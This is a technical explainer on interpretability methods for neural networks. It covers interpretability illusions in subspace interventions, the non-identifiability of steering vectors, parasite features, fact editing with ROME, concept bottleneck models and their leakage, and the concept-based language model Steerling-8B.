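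The count of characters in a line affects the output from outside the J-space. A concept can do this for several reasons. The simplest is that the lens has no single vector for it, because the lens has one vector per token and many concepts take more than one token to express. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, can only appear as "prompt" and "injection" separately. The same public collection includes a "template lens" with directions for more than 13,000 words and phrases, such as "ice cream" and "New Zealand", but someone still has to draw up the list.

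Butlin and colleagues distinguish the J-space from the W-space, their name for the representations that the model can report and reason with. The J-space may have separate vectors for "Dog", "dog" and the French "chien" where the W-space has only one, and it may lack a vector for "sheepdog". They accept that Claude has some representations with these properties, but they are not yet convinced that those representations form a single system with shared mechanisms.

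Averaging can also hide a direction's influence. Suppose a direction raises the score of "yes" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so the lens shows no connection between the direction and "yes", even though the direction changes the score in every context. Real effects may not cancel exactly, but in Shafran and Geva's tests the best direction for a concept varied greatly between contexts, and an average over a thousand texts will miss much of that variation.

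One part of a network can pass information directly to another in a format that the rest of the network can't use. The model has had extensive practice at breaking lines, and a dedicated mechanism can do this without making the character count available for the model to report. Gurnee and colleagues, who have also used the lens in alignment audits of Claude, warn that a harmful behaviour could become automatic in the same way.

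## What a successful intervention leaves unproven

When researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside Claude, its answer changed from 8 legs to 6. An edit like this shows that a direction can change the output, but the model may not rely on that direction when nobody intervenes. The edit could have activated a pathway that the network never normally uses, or pushed the activation into a state that no text produces. Many other vectors might have had the same effect, and the edit may have changed more than the intended concept.

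### A route that opens only during the edit

Suppose one component of a network holds two numbers, h₁ and h₂. The first, h₁, is 1 on French text and −1 on English text, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read h₂, but it is 0 on all text. The network gets its information about language from a third number, b, which bypasses this component and is also 1 on French text and −1 on English text. The network writes French if the score 2h₂ + b is positive.

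An experimenter runs the network on English text and copies part of the component's activation from French text, as in distributed alignment search.

| What the experimenter copies | (h₁, h₂) | b | Score | Language of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | English |
| h₁ | (1, 0) | −1 | −1 | English |
| h₂ | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | English |
| The whole component | (1, 0) | −1 | −1 | English |
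| The diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | −1 | 1 | French |

The component along the diagonal direction is −0.71 in the English activation and 0.71 in the French one, so copying the French component into the English activation adds (1, 1). The score then exactly equals its French value, although this component plays no part in choosing the language. The two texts differ along the diagonal only because they differ in h₁, while the effect on the output comes entirely from h₂.

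The example adapts a toy network from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), which calls h₁ disconnected, h₂ dormant and the result an interpretability illusion. The same illusion could arise in real networks, which have many disconnected dimensions. A feed-forward block in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions, called the null space, are disconnected from everything later.

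Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands a drink to someone. The right next word is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found attention heads in layers 7 and 8 that detect whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads that use this signal to pick the other name. The feed-forward block of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and contributes little to the task. The researchers searched for a direction that carries the order of the names, both in this block and in the residual stream just after it, and then swapped the activation's value along that direction between sentences with the names reversed. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name (in log-odds) each swap removed. A value above 100% means that the model preferred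 the wrong name on average.

| What they swapped | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8% | 124% |
| The direction found by the search | 47% | 141% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 128% |

In the feed-forward block, as in the toy example, one direction has an effect that the whole block lacks, and most of that effect depends on the disconnected part. The residual stream, where "disconnected" means unread by the three heads known to use the signal, does not show this pattern. After the experimenters replaced the block's weights with random ones, which cannot have learned anything about names, the search also found a direction with an even stronger effect.

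### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion", arguing that a direction the network uses can also lie partly in the null space. In the toy example, they treat all three numbers as one layer, (h₁, h₂, b), in which copying b is the faithful edit. But b also has a disconnected part, because raising b by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the score unchanged. They calculate that removing that part leaves only 20% of the edit's effect, so the test would wrongly reject this edit.

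The 20% arises because they leave the remaining direction at its reduced length. Rescaled to length 1, as swaps along a direction normally require, it transfers the full effect, but the illusory diagonal then passes the test too. Only one direction in the three-number layer affects the score, and removing the disconnected part from either edit leaves that same direction. The test therefore detects the illusion in the two-number component but is useless in the three-number layer. Makelov and colleagues accept that their verdict depends on where they draw the boundaries between components. They defend the usual boundaries because attention heads and feed-forward blocks seem to do different kinds of work.

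Wu and colleagues also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The swap in the feed-forward block made the model choose the wrong name only 4% of the time, compared with 75% in the residual stream, and they would count 4% as a failure to find anything. They point out that a swap can halve the log-odds without changing any answers if the model was already nearly undecided. Here, though, the right name is normally about 33 times as likely as the wrong one, and halving the log-odds reduces that to about 6 times.

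Their objection to a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues found similar directions in GPT-2 XL that made it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce one answer, and it would probably fail on any other fact.

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues' own search succeeded 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% of the time in the feed-forward block.

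### Different vectors with the same effect

Adding a small vector v to an activation changes the next-token scores by about Jv, where J is the Jacobian of the scores at that activation. If another vector n has no effect, so that Jn = 0, then J(v + n) = Jv, and v and v + n steer the model identically. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) concludes from this that which of infinitely many vectors represents a trait such as politeness cannot be determined from a change in behaviour.

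The argument holds only if the edits are small enough for J to remain accurate and J's rank is lower than the number of entries in the activation. The vector n must also have no effect on any prompt used to compare the two vectors, even though J changes from prompt to prompt. The proof therefore doesn't establish exact equivalence across all text. Approximate equivalence is more plausible, because Shafran and Geva found that only about 1% of directions matter much in any one context.

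Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the null space from how activations vary over 200 prompts, which gives 57 to 63 active directions out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. This is a poor substitute for measuring J, because 200 prompts cannot reveal more than 200 directions and because the estimate wrongly includes dormant directions in the null space. Activations don't vary along dormant directions, but changes along them do affect the output.

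The paper's experiments steered Llama and the smaller Qwen2.5 3B towards five traits, with and without adding a random vector perpendicular to the steering vector. Classifiers scored the replies almost equally, with average differences of 0.12 and 0.13 standard deviations. But in Qwen, adding the random vector moved the next-token scores 85 to 105% as far as the steering itself had. In a further test, the difference in truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 standard deviations, which the paper attributes to noisy classifiers. The experiments support the modest conclusion that many vectors can get similar scores for a trait, so a good score doesn't single out one of them.

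A vector that successfully steers a model may not match a concept the model represents in another basis. *Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla, ICML 2026) tested this with 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. If a steering vector encodes a concept, that concept's feature should be prominent when the vector is broken down into sparse autoencoder features. The feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, and no combination of method and layer did significantly better than chance. Vectors trained by gradient descent changed behaviour the most, yet they were nearly perpendicular to the matching features.

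The features may be partly at fault. In AxBench, features chosen by their labels were mediocre at detecting the concepts they were named for, so a steering vector could fail to match the feature labeled with a concept and still represent that concept. Still, Shukla's result shows that when a vector steers successfully, this is no evidence that the autoencoder feature with the same name is involved.

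### Maps that can find almost any algorithm

Distributed alignment search, which normally uses rotations to map activations to concepts, has a similar problem if the map is too flexible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak conditions every network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations, that every layer can lead to every output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

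Roughly, this works because each activation identifies its input. A flexible enough map can identify the two inputs in a swap, compute the algorithm's output itself, and return an activation that makes the network produce that output.

In practice, such maps achieved 100% agreement on sentences like the one about Mary and John, even in language models with random weights, which cannot solve the task. Agreement was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Linear maps followed the model's progress during training more closely, though Sutter and colleagues say they have no formal argument for preferring linear maps on that basis. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some practical support, reporting no known case of a pretrained language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly.

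Interventions that use linear maps can also succeed on a feature the model does not use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, invented a grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". No competent model follows this rule. Yet in Pythia 1B, a rotation followed by a linear map of just two coordinates produced a "feature" through which swapping the subject's gender changed the verb's number. The map had joined a direction that separates the genders to an unrelated direction that controls verbs. Neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant, so this can happen in the residual stream too.

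The same method produced a more plausible feature for addition in Llama 3.1 8B. When the model computes 27 + 64 = 91, it might store the fact that it has to carry a one. If so, swapping in "no carry" from another sum should change the answer to 81, and with the right map it did. But removing the two directions involved reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at 99.1%. The supposed carry feature could therefore control the answer even though the model could add almost as well without it.

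Sutter and colleagues also moved activations around the plane spanned by these two directions and recorded the output at each point. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, the activations for singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions where the network produces singular and plural verbs. For the carry feature, sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, while the output changed along the other.

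### Activations that no text produces

The diagonal swap in the toy example set h₂ to 1, a value that no text produces. Training only shapes how a network responds to the activations it encounters, so its response to other activations may reveal little about its normal computation. Even when the swapped values come from real inputs, a swap along one direction combines two inputs and can create an activation that no single input produces. Wu and colleagues write that interchange interventions stay within the activations that inputs can produce, which is true when the whole layer comes from one input.

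According to Sutter and colleagues, Grant and colleagues (2025) distinguish harmless departures from natural activations, which stay in the null space, from pernicious ones, which activate representations outside the normal range. Someone who only wants the model to write good French may accept even a pernicious departure, but it weakens the claim that the model normally writes French the way it did under the intervention.

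One can detect such a departure by comparing an edited component's behaviour with its normal behaviour. Makelov and colleagues split their direction in the feed-forward block into connected and disconnected parts. On ordinary sentences, the disconnected part separated the two name orders much better than the connected part did. They also measured the block's contribution to the signal that later heads use. This contribution normally differed only slightly between the name orders, but after the swap it differed strongly and in the opposite direction.

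One recommended precaution is to intervene in the residual stream, because everything computed earlier at that position must pass through it. An edit there can't add a signal to a side branch that the real signal bypasses. Another precaution is to use only values that some real input produces, though for partial swaps this only reduces the problem.

A parasite feature may pass a check for unusual activations. The direction that controls the verb is active in ordinary sentences, so the edited activation can resemble one that the model often has for other inputs. To catch this, a check would have to test whether the activation is normal for this particular input, which is harder to define.

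### Side effects on other concepts

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether concepts that look separate in the activations can also be changed separately. They generated sentences with known values for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Pythia 70M and Gemma 2 2B. Most features responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many features. Given these results, one would expect editing a feature to leave the other concepts unchanged.

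To test this, they set a feature to five times its highest normal value and used probes on the last layer to measure the effect on every concept. A feature's selectivity is the size of its effect on its own concept divided by the total size of its effects on all the others. Average selectivity was around 0.3 for most autoencoders, so the side effects, summed over several concepts, were about three times as large as the intended effect. A typical unrelated concept may still have changed less than the intended one. Some features were much more selective, with values near or above 1.

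Raising the correlation between concepts in the autoencoders' training data, even to 0.9, had little effect on this pattern, so the interference doesn't seem to come mainly from confusion between concepts that occur together.

The side effects were at least predictable. When Mueller and colleagues edited two features together, the result was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects. Suppose one feature raises positive sentiment by 2 and past tense by 1, while another raises only past tense, by 2. Together they raise sentiment by 2 and tense by 3. The features don't interact, but the first still can't change sentiment without also changing tense. Someone could in principle cancel that change by turning the second feature down by half as much, but they would need to know about the side effect, and a test that measures only one concept would miss it. Mueller and colleagues measured these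 effects with probes and used very strong edits, so their results don't show how often readers would notice the side effects in generated text.

### Editing a fact where it is not stored

A successful edit also doesn't show where the model keeps the information. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes this point formally, noting that agreement between a network and an algorithm under matching interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable.

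ROME, a method for editing facts in a language model, can make the model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. It changes the output matrix W of one feed-forward block to W + abᵀ, which adds (b · x)a to the block's output for an activation x. The vector b responds to the subject, here the Eiffel Tower, and a promotes the new answer. ROME was designed to edit the layers that activation patching had identified as storing facts. But *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that such edits also work in layers where the fact is supposedly not stored.

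Makelov and colleagues explain this with the same mechanism as their illusion. A block's null space usually contains some direction that distinguishes the subject, even if no later layer uses it. The edit connects that direction to the new answer, so it can work even if the block doesn't store the old fact. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they closely imitated ROME by changing the activation along a single direction. When they removed that direction's disconnected part, the success score fell below 0.001, where 1 means the model is certain of the new answer.

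Adding a new connection is a legitimate way to edit a model, but its success doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer. The new connection may also leave related knowledge unchanged, and earlier studies found that editing one fact often fails to update others that logically follow from it.

### Controls

Comparing an edit with random directions shows whether any edit of that size would have worked. It doesn't reveal dormant pathways or parasite features, because a random direction is very unlikely to combine the right two parts. A better control for a search is to run it where it should fail, such as on a network with random weights or on an invented rule of grammar. If it succeeds there too, its success on the real question is weak evidence.

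Edits also need to be the same size for a fair comparison. Venkatesh and Kurapath report that adding a perpendicular vector to a steering vector moved Qwen's next-token scores 27 to 33% less than replacing the steering vector with a random one of equal length. They take this as further evidence of equivalence. But replacing a vector moves the activation about √2 times as far as adding a perpendicular vector of the same length, so even a network equally sensitive in all directions would show a difference of about 29%. The difference was larger in Llama, up to 53%, so edit size may not explain all of it there.

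Testing an intervention in new contexts reveals overfitting, as it did for the flexible maps that failed on unfamiliar names. It is less useful for detecting the other problems, because the illusory direction in GPT-2 still had its effect with new names, places and sentence templates, and the parasite features worked on held-out examples.

A successful swap is evidence that a direction is sufficient to change the behaviour, but showing that the direction is necessary takes a separate test. The carry feature passed the test of sufficiency and seems to have failed the test of necessity. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues) includes both requirements in its definition of a concept. A concept distinguishes two behaviours if changing it can turn one into the other and changing any other single concept cannot. The paper proves that one can recover such concepts, up to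 their order and scale, if each one distinguishes some pair of behaviours and the behaviours depend log-linearly on the concepts. Nobody can verify that these assumptions hold in a real model.

Removal isn't a perfect test either. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that later components may have compensated for the missing carry feature. One could check this by holding those components at their normal values.

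## Models built to predict through named concepts

Researchers found the carry feature by searching a trained network. A concept bottleneck model needs no such search because its designers choose the concepts before training. The network must compute a value for each concept and make its prediction from those values.

### From input to concepts to output

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern neural networks. Their models have two parts:

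concept values = g(input)

output = f(concept values)

For a knee x-ray, g estimates concepts that radiologists use, such as how far the joint space has narrowed and whether there is a bone spur. Then f grades the severity of arthritis from these estimates. To build such a model, Koh and colleagues take an ordinary network, resize one layer so that it has one neuron per concept, and train each neuron to match human labels for its concept. The model needs these labels only during training.

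Suppose f is linear, with these invented weights:

severity = 0.2 + 1.5 × narrowing + 1.0 × spur

If g estimates 0.8 for narrowing and 0.9 for the spur, the predicted severity is 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.3. If a radiologist then notices that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and sets its value to 0, the prediction falls to 1.4. The radiologist can calculate this change in advance as 1.0 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.9. The edit doesn't need a decoder like a sparse autoencoder's, because f reads the concept values directly.

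This architecture guarantees that every value with a nonzero weight affects the output, and that the image can affect the output only through these values. It doesn't guarantee that a neuron responds to the concept it is named after. If the "spur" neuron responds instead to a marker that one hospital puts on x-rays of severe cases, the formula is the same, and setting the value to 0 still lowers the prediction by 0.9. The evidence for the name is that the neuron's values match the labels on new examples, which is the same kind of evidence that supports a probe. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a model relying on misleading correlations can still match the labels if the test examples contain the same correlations.

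### Three ways to train the two parts

An independent bottleneck trains f on the true concept labels and g separately, so f receives g's estimates only when the model is in use. A sequential bottleneck trains g first and then trains f on g's estimates. A joint bottleneck trains both at once to minimise

error in the output + λ × error in the concepts

As λ approaches zero, the joint bottleneck becomes an ordinary network whose middle layer can hold anything.

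Koh and colleagues tested all three bottleneck models on 36,369 knee x-rays with 10 concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour. On the x-rays, where severity runs from 0 to 3, the bottleneck models had typical errors of 0.42 to 0.44, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. The joint model misidentified the species in 19.9% of bird photographs, the other two in about 24%, and an ordinary network in 17.5%. The bottleneck models also estimated the concepts more accurately than linear probes on an ordinary network, with about 3% of the bird attributes wrong instead of 9%.

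To simulate an expert who corrects the model, the experimenters replaced its estimates with the dataset's labels. Correcting two of the ten x-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. As expected, the independent model, whose f was trained on true values, did slightly worse than the others without corrections and best once every concept had been corrected. The results are optimistic because no radiologist took part, and the bird experiment assumed that experts never misidentify an attribute and that all birds of a species look alike.

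In one case, with λ = 0.01 on the x-rays, replacing the joint model's concept estimates with the true values made its grades slightly less accurate.

### How a correct correction can make the prediction worse

Suppose a jointly trained model gives "spur" the value 0.9 for knees with a spur and severe arthritis, and 0.6 for knees with a spur and mild arthritis. Both values are above 0.5, so both count as correct detections. The rest of the model learns

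severity = 10 × spur − 6

which gives the right grades, 3 and 0. A radiologist looking at a mild case confirms that there is a spur and sets the value to 1. The prediction jumps from 0 to 4, which isn't even on the scale. The correction was true, but it erased the information about severity that the model had stored in the size of the number.

Researchers call this extra information "leakage". "Soft" concept values, which are probabilities or scores, can contain it even when the concept estimates are perfectly accurate by the usual standard.

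*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a model that classifies handwritten digits as even or odd using concepts for only two of the ten digits. With true yes-or-no concept values, the model could classify those two digits correctly but would have to guess for the other eight, for an accuracy of about 60%. With soft values, it reached high accuracy. The concept values for the other eight digits are all low, but they still vary with the digit's shape, and f can learn to use this variation.

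Leakage thus doesn't require training g on the final task, but joint training encourages more of it because only joint training rewards g for putting the answer itself into the concept layer. When *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) tested bottlenecks with a single concept, the independent and sequential models predicted about as well as a model given the true concept value.

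### Measuring and reducing leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage with mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept value Ĉ leaks information about the output label Y if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the concept's true value. Among knees with a spur, half of them severe and half mild, the true label "spur" contains no information about severity. The values 0.9 and 0.6 distinguish the two groups completely, so they contain one bit. A concept value can also leak information about other concepts.

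Mutual information is hard to estimate from data, so researchers use approximations. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures how much soft values reveal about the label beyond what the "hard", yes-or-no values reveal. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimate leakage with trained classifiers and find that the choice of classifier affects how stable the estimate is. They tested mostly on synthetic data.

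The leakage score in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares two linear classifiers that predict the label, one from the true concepts and one from the model's estimates of them. It is above zero only if the estimates predict the label better for some subset of the concepts. The score is simple to apply, but it could miss leakage in a model with inaccurate concepts, because the errors may lower accuracy as much as the leaked information raises it.

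The most direct remedy is to round each value to 0 or 1. In the spur example, both groups of knees would then have the value 1, so the model would have to predict the same grade for both. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes rounding as preventing leakage but reducing accuracy. It also describes a compromise that draws random yes-or-no values from the estimated probabilities and averages the resulting predictions. Independent training helps too, because f learns only from true labels and so does not learn to decode the traces in g's estimates.

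A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) trained four kinds of model once each and measured leakage as how much more their concept values revealed about the label than the true concept values did. The original type of bottleneck scored 0.052, two later designs scored 0.098 and 0.108, and ECBM scored 0.002. But ECBM predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concept values don't need to contain extra information about the label.

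### Side channels

Preventing leakage costs accuracy when the chosen concepts don't determine the answer. Yeh and colleagues describe a completeness score for this:

(best accuracy from the concept values − chance) / (accuracy of the full model − chance)

Leaving out a single concept can reduce the score from 1 to 0. Suppose the task is to say whether an odd number of ten tossed coins landed heads. Someone who knows all ten results can always answer correctly, but someone who knows nine has to guess.

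Designers therefore often add a side channel, a second route from the input to the output. Koh and colleagues discussed this option and its main drawback, which is that the side channel may also respond to the named concepts. For example, a model might compute severity as spur + s(image), where s also detects the spur and contributes 0.9 because of it. Changing the named value from 1 to 0 lowers the prediction by 1, its full direct contribution, but the prediction remains 0.9 higher than it would be if the spur were absent from the image.

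Concept embedding models give f a vector for each concept instead of one number. This brings their accuracy close to that of ordinary networks, but the vector can hold much more information unrelated to the concept's name. "In Defense of Information Leakage" treats side channels as another form of leakage because they may carry information about both the label and the named concepts.

### Changing the model's mind and changing the world

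Even a bottleneck without leakage or side channels shows only how the model responds to a concept value, not whether the concept affects the outcome in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong value for swelling can improve a model's prediction of arthritis, even though making a patient's knee swell would not give them arthritis.

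*Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second kind of causation. An ordinary bottleneck might predict lung cancer from both smoking and coughing, and someone could wrongly conclude that cough medicine reduces the risk of cancer. The paper's models arrange the concepts in a graph whose arrows represent causes in the world. If smoking has arrows to both coughing and cancer, changing the value for smoking changes the other two, but changing the value for coughing does not affect the value for cancer.

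Ignoring the cough is right when someone is deciding on a treatment, but not always when someone is correcting a mistake. If the model is unsure whether the patient smokes, the patient's cough is evidence about cancer that an ordinary bottleneck can use.

De Felice and colleagues build the graph automatically. An algorithm first finds the arrows that fit the data, but the data often can't determine which way an arrow should point. For each unresolved case, they ask a language model with access to relevant documents ten times and use the most common answer. Repetition reduces random errors but not mistakes that the language model makes consistently.

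Each concept V is then a weighted sum of its direct causes:

V = θ₁ × cause₁ + θ₂ × cause₂ + …

A second network calculates new weights θ for every input. De Felice and colleagues report that their models match the accuracy of ordinary networks, and that correcting one concept improves the concepts downstream of it more than in earlier designs. But the changing weights also let information bypass the named causes. If a cause has the value 1, the weight alone determines its contribution, and the weight can depend on anything in the image. De Felice and colleagues prove that their model can approximate any function regardless of the graph, so high accuracy is not evidence that the graph is correct.

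They say that they do not identify the true equations, but that the graph and their approximation are enough for reliable interventions. The second claim seems too strong, because a correct graph determines which quantities should change when someone stops smoking, but not by how much, and the graph itself may be wrong.

### Adding a bottleneck to a trained network

Having people label every concept is expensive. De Felice and colleagues follow an approach that avoids this, in which a language model lists concepts relevant to the task and a model trained on images and captions scores how well each image matches each concept's name. The training labels are then only as accurate as these scores.

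One can also add a bottleneck on top of a trained network without changing the network. The concept values are dot products between the network's activation and a set of concept vectors, and a small new output layer learns to predict from them. These values are the outputs of linear probes, so a "French" value may still partly detect cooking. The new model relies on the values because its output layer receives nothing else, but this isn't evidence that the original network relied on them.

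A variant that Yeh and colleagues describe keeps the original outputs. It approximates the weight vector w of each class in the last layer as a sum of a few concept vectors with positive coefficients:

w ≈ α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + …

The class's score, w · x, then splits into one contribution per concept, αᵢ(cᵢ · x), plus a remainder that the approximation misses. For example, a score of 5 might consist of 2 from "stripes", 1 from "grass" and 2 from the remainder.

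### A language model with 33,732 named concepts

Text generation needs many more concepts than grading x-rays does. Sun and colleagues' CB-LLMs, an earlier series of bottleneck language models, used concepts that ChatGPT suggested for particular datasets of reviews and news, such as "sport" and "business" for news. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, consider such sets too narrow for a general model and train one with 33,732 named concepts. The company Guide Labs released the 8-billion-parameter model in February with the announcement *Steerling-8B* (2026).

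Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which means that it starts from masked tokens and fills them in, here in blocks of 64, instead of always writing the next token. After its last layer, it splits the activation x at each position into three parts:

x = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Each kᵢ is a value between 0 and 1 for a named, or "known", concept, and Kᵢ is that concept's embedding, a vector the model learns along with its other parameters. The second sum has the same form and covers 101,196 "unknown" concepts, which have no labels during training. The residual ε is whatever the two sums leave out. Because the output map is linear, each token y's score is the sum of a contribution from every concept, such as kᵢKᵢ · γ(y), and one from the residual.

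This decomposition is exact, but it doesn't force predictions to go through the named concepts. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes cutting the direct path from the activation to the output so that every prediction has to go through concepts, but the residual ε in the published model restores that path. Because ε is defined as x minus the two sums, the three parts always add up to x, and the output is the same as it would be without the concept layer. Anyone who edits a concept value must therefore keep ε at its old value, because recalculating it would cancel the edit.

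Randomly dropping the residual, ε, during training discourages the model from relying on it. Madsen and colleagues also tried removing ε from a smaller model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, levelled off around 31% instead of 36%, so they kept the residual.

The unknown concepts give the model a second way to bypass the named ones. They are trained to match what remains of the activation after the labelled concepts are subtracted. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents them as concepts that the model has discovered. Like the features of a sparse autoencoder, they need to be named afterwards, and those names may be wrong.

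### How much passes through the named concepts

Madsen and colleagues use a score called concept contribution to measure how much of the output comes from the concept layer. For each token, they add the absolute size of the known concepts' combined contribution to that of the unknown concepts' combined contribution, then divide by the same sum plus the absolute size of the residual's contribution. The score was 0.876 for the base model and 0.893 after instruction training.

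These figures do not reveal the share of the named concepts, because known and unknown concepts both count. Three invented cases with the same result show how much this can hide:

| From known concepts | From unknown concepts | From the residual | Token's total score | Concept contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 0.89 |
| 4 | −4 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |

In the second case, the named concepts supply only a ninth of the score. In the third, the known and unknown concepts cancel out, so the total equals the residual. A separate figure for the named concepts would be more informative, as would a test that removes the unknown concepts and the residual and measures what the model can still do.

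### Are the names right?

An automatic system produced the concept labels for Steerling's training text. A language model tagged 44 million passages, software grouped the tags into concepts, and a classifier then labelled the whole training corpus. In a test on 100 concepts, people saw only the words most characteristic of each one. They found a recognisable concept 55% of the time and a noisy or incoherent list 17% of the time. Other people rated how well various names fit the words for a smaller set of concepts. The system's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by humans.

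These ratings concern the labels. To check the model itself, Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate how well each concept's name matches the tokens its embedding promotes. The base model averaged 3.77 out of 5. This is useful evidence because the main training objective doesn't directly link a concept's embedding to particular words.

Several parts of the training are meant to reduce leakage. For much of training, the model often uses the labels in place of its own estimates of the known concepts, as in an independent bottleneck, but it does this less often as training goes on. In a small test, phasing out the labels entirely during the first stage of training left the match between embeddings and names at about 2.6 instead of 3.7. Learning to predict text seems to move the embeddings away from their names unless the model also uses the labels.

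Another penalty discourages correlation between the known and unknown parts of the activation. It fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in the second stage of training but rose to 2.86 after instruction training, as the two parts became more correlated. The penalty measures only linear relationships, so even if it were zero, the unknown concepts could still contain information about the named ones.

### The cost in performance

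Steerling's base model averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six older open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged 57.8% and ranged from 48.2% to 67.3%. The gap was larger after instruction training, when Steerling averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

These comparisons can't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, because the models also differ in data, computation and, in most cases, how they generate text. Madsen and colleagues provide a better test by training a series of smaller models with and without the layer. They conclude that the layer worsens performance by a small amount that stays fixed as computation increases. However, the largest of these runs used about 250 times less computation than Steerling-8B. Extrapolating from the smaller models with the concept layer gave a predicted loss of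 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72. The layer's effect at 8 billion parameters is probably modest, but this estimate relies on extrapolation.

### Where the steering takes place

Steerling's steering method changes activations before the concept layer rather than changing a concept value directly, though Madsen and colleagues present steering as a benefit of that layer. The method scales the concept's embedding to length 1 and adds a multiple of it to the activations at positions that are still masked, in every layer from a chosen one onward. Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* also describes injecting embeddings into masked positions. This is ordinary activation steering, except that the vector comes from the model's parameters rather than from example texts.

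To make strengths comparable between concepts, the method sets

strength = τ / max over y of (e · γ(y))

where τ is the same for all concepts. The denominator is the most that a unit of e can directly raise the score of any token. With τ = 10, a direction that raises its favourite token by 0.5 per unit gets a strength of 20, and one that raises it by 2 gets a strength of 5. This calibration leaves out the layers between the injection and the output. It also ignores how likely the concept's words already are, which strongly affects the result according to Shafran and Geva.

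The model uses its concept embeddings to make predictions, and Madsen and colleagues argue that this makes their vectors better than those of other methods. But the model uses an embedding only after the last layer, and nothing in the original training made the same direction mean the same thing in earlier layers. In a late checkpoint from the first stage of training, roughly a third of concepts had values that stayed near zero when their embeddings were added to the activations, at any strength. Madsen and colleagues associate this failure with rarer concepts.

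They fixed this by training the model to respond. In four short phases, they injected embeddings and rewarded the model both for raising the matching concept value and for favouring words typical of the concept. A language model then rated texts from 0 to 2 for the concept and for quality:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, before the second stage | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
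| Steering, before the second stage | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the second stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Some of the improvement came from parts of the second stage other than the steering phases. In a shorter test, the harmonic mean was 1.09 without those phases and 1.19 with them. The table has no prompting score for the improved model, which may also have become better at following prompts.

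Suppressing a concept takes two steps. The method first injects the concept's embedding with a negative sign before the concept layer, then lowers the scores of tokens that the embedding favours after that layer. The second step leaves other tokens alone, because subtracting the embedding's effect from every score would raise the scores of tokens it disfavours. When Madsen and colleagues tried such a subtraction for academic publishing, it promoted unrelated words such as "breakpoints".

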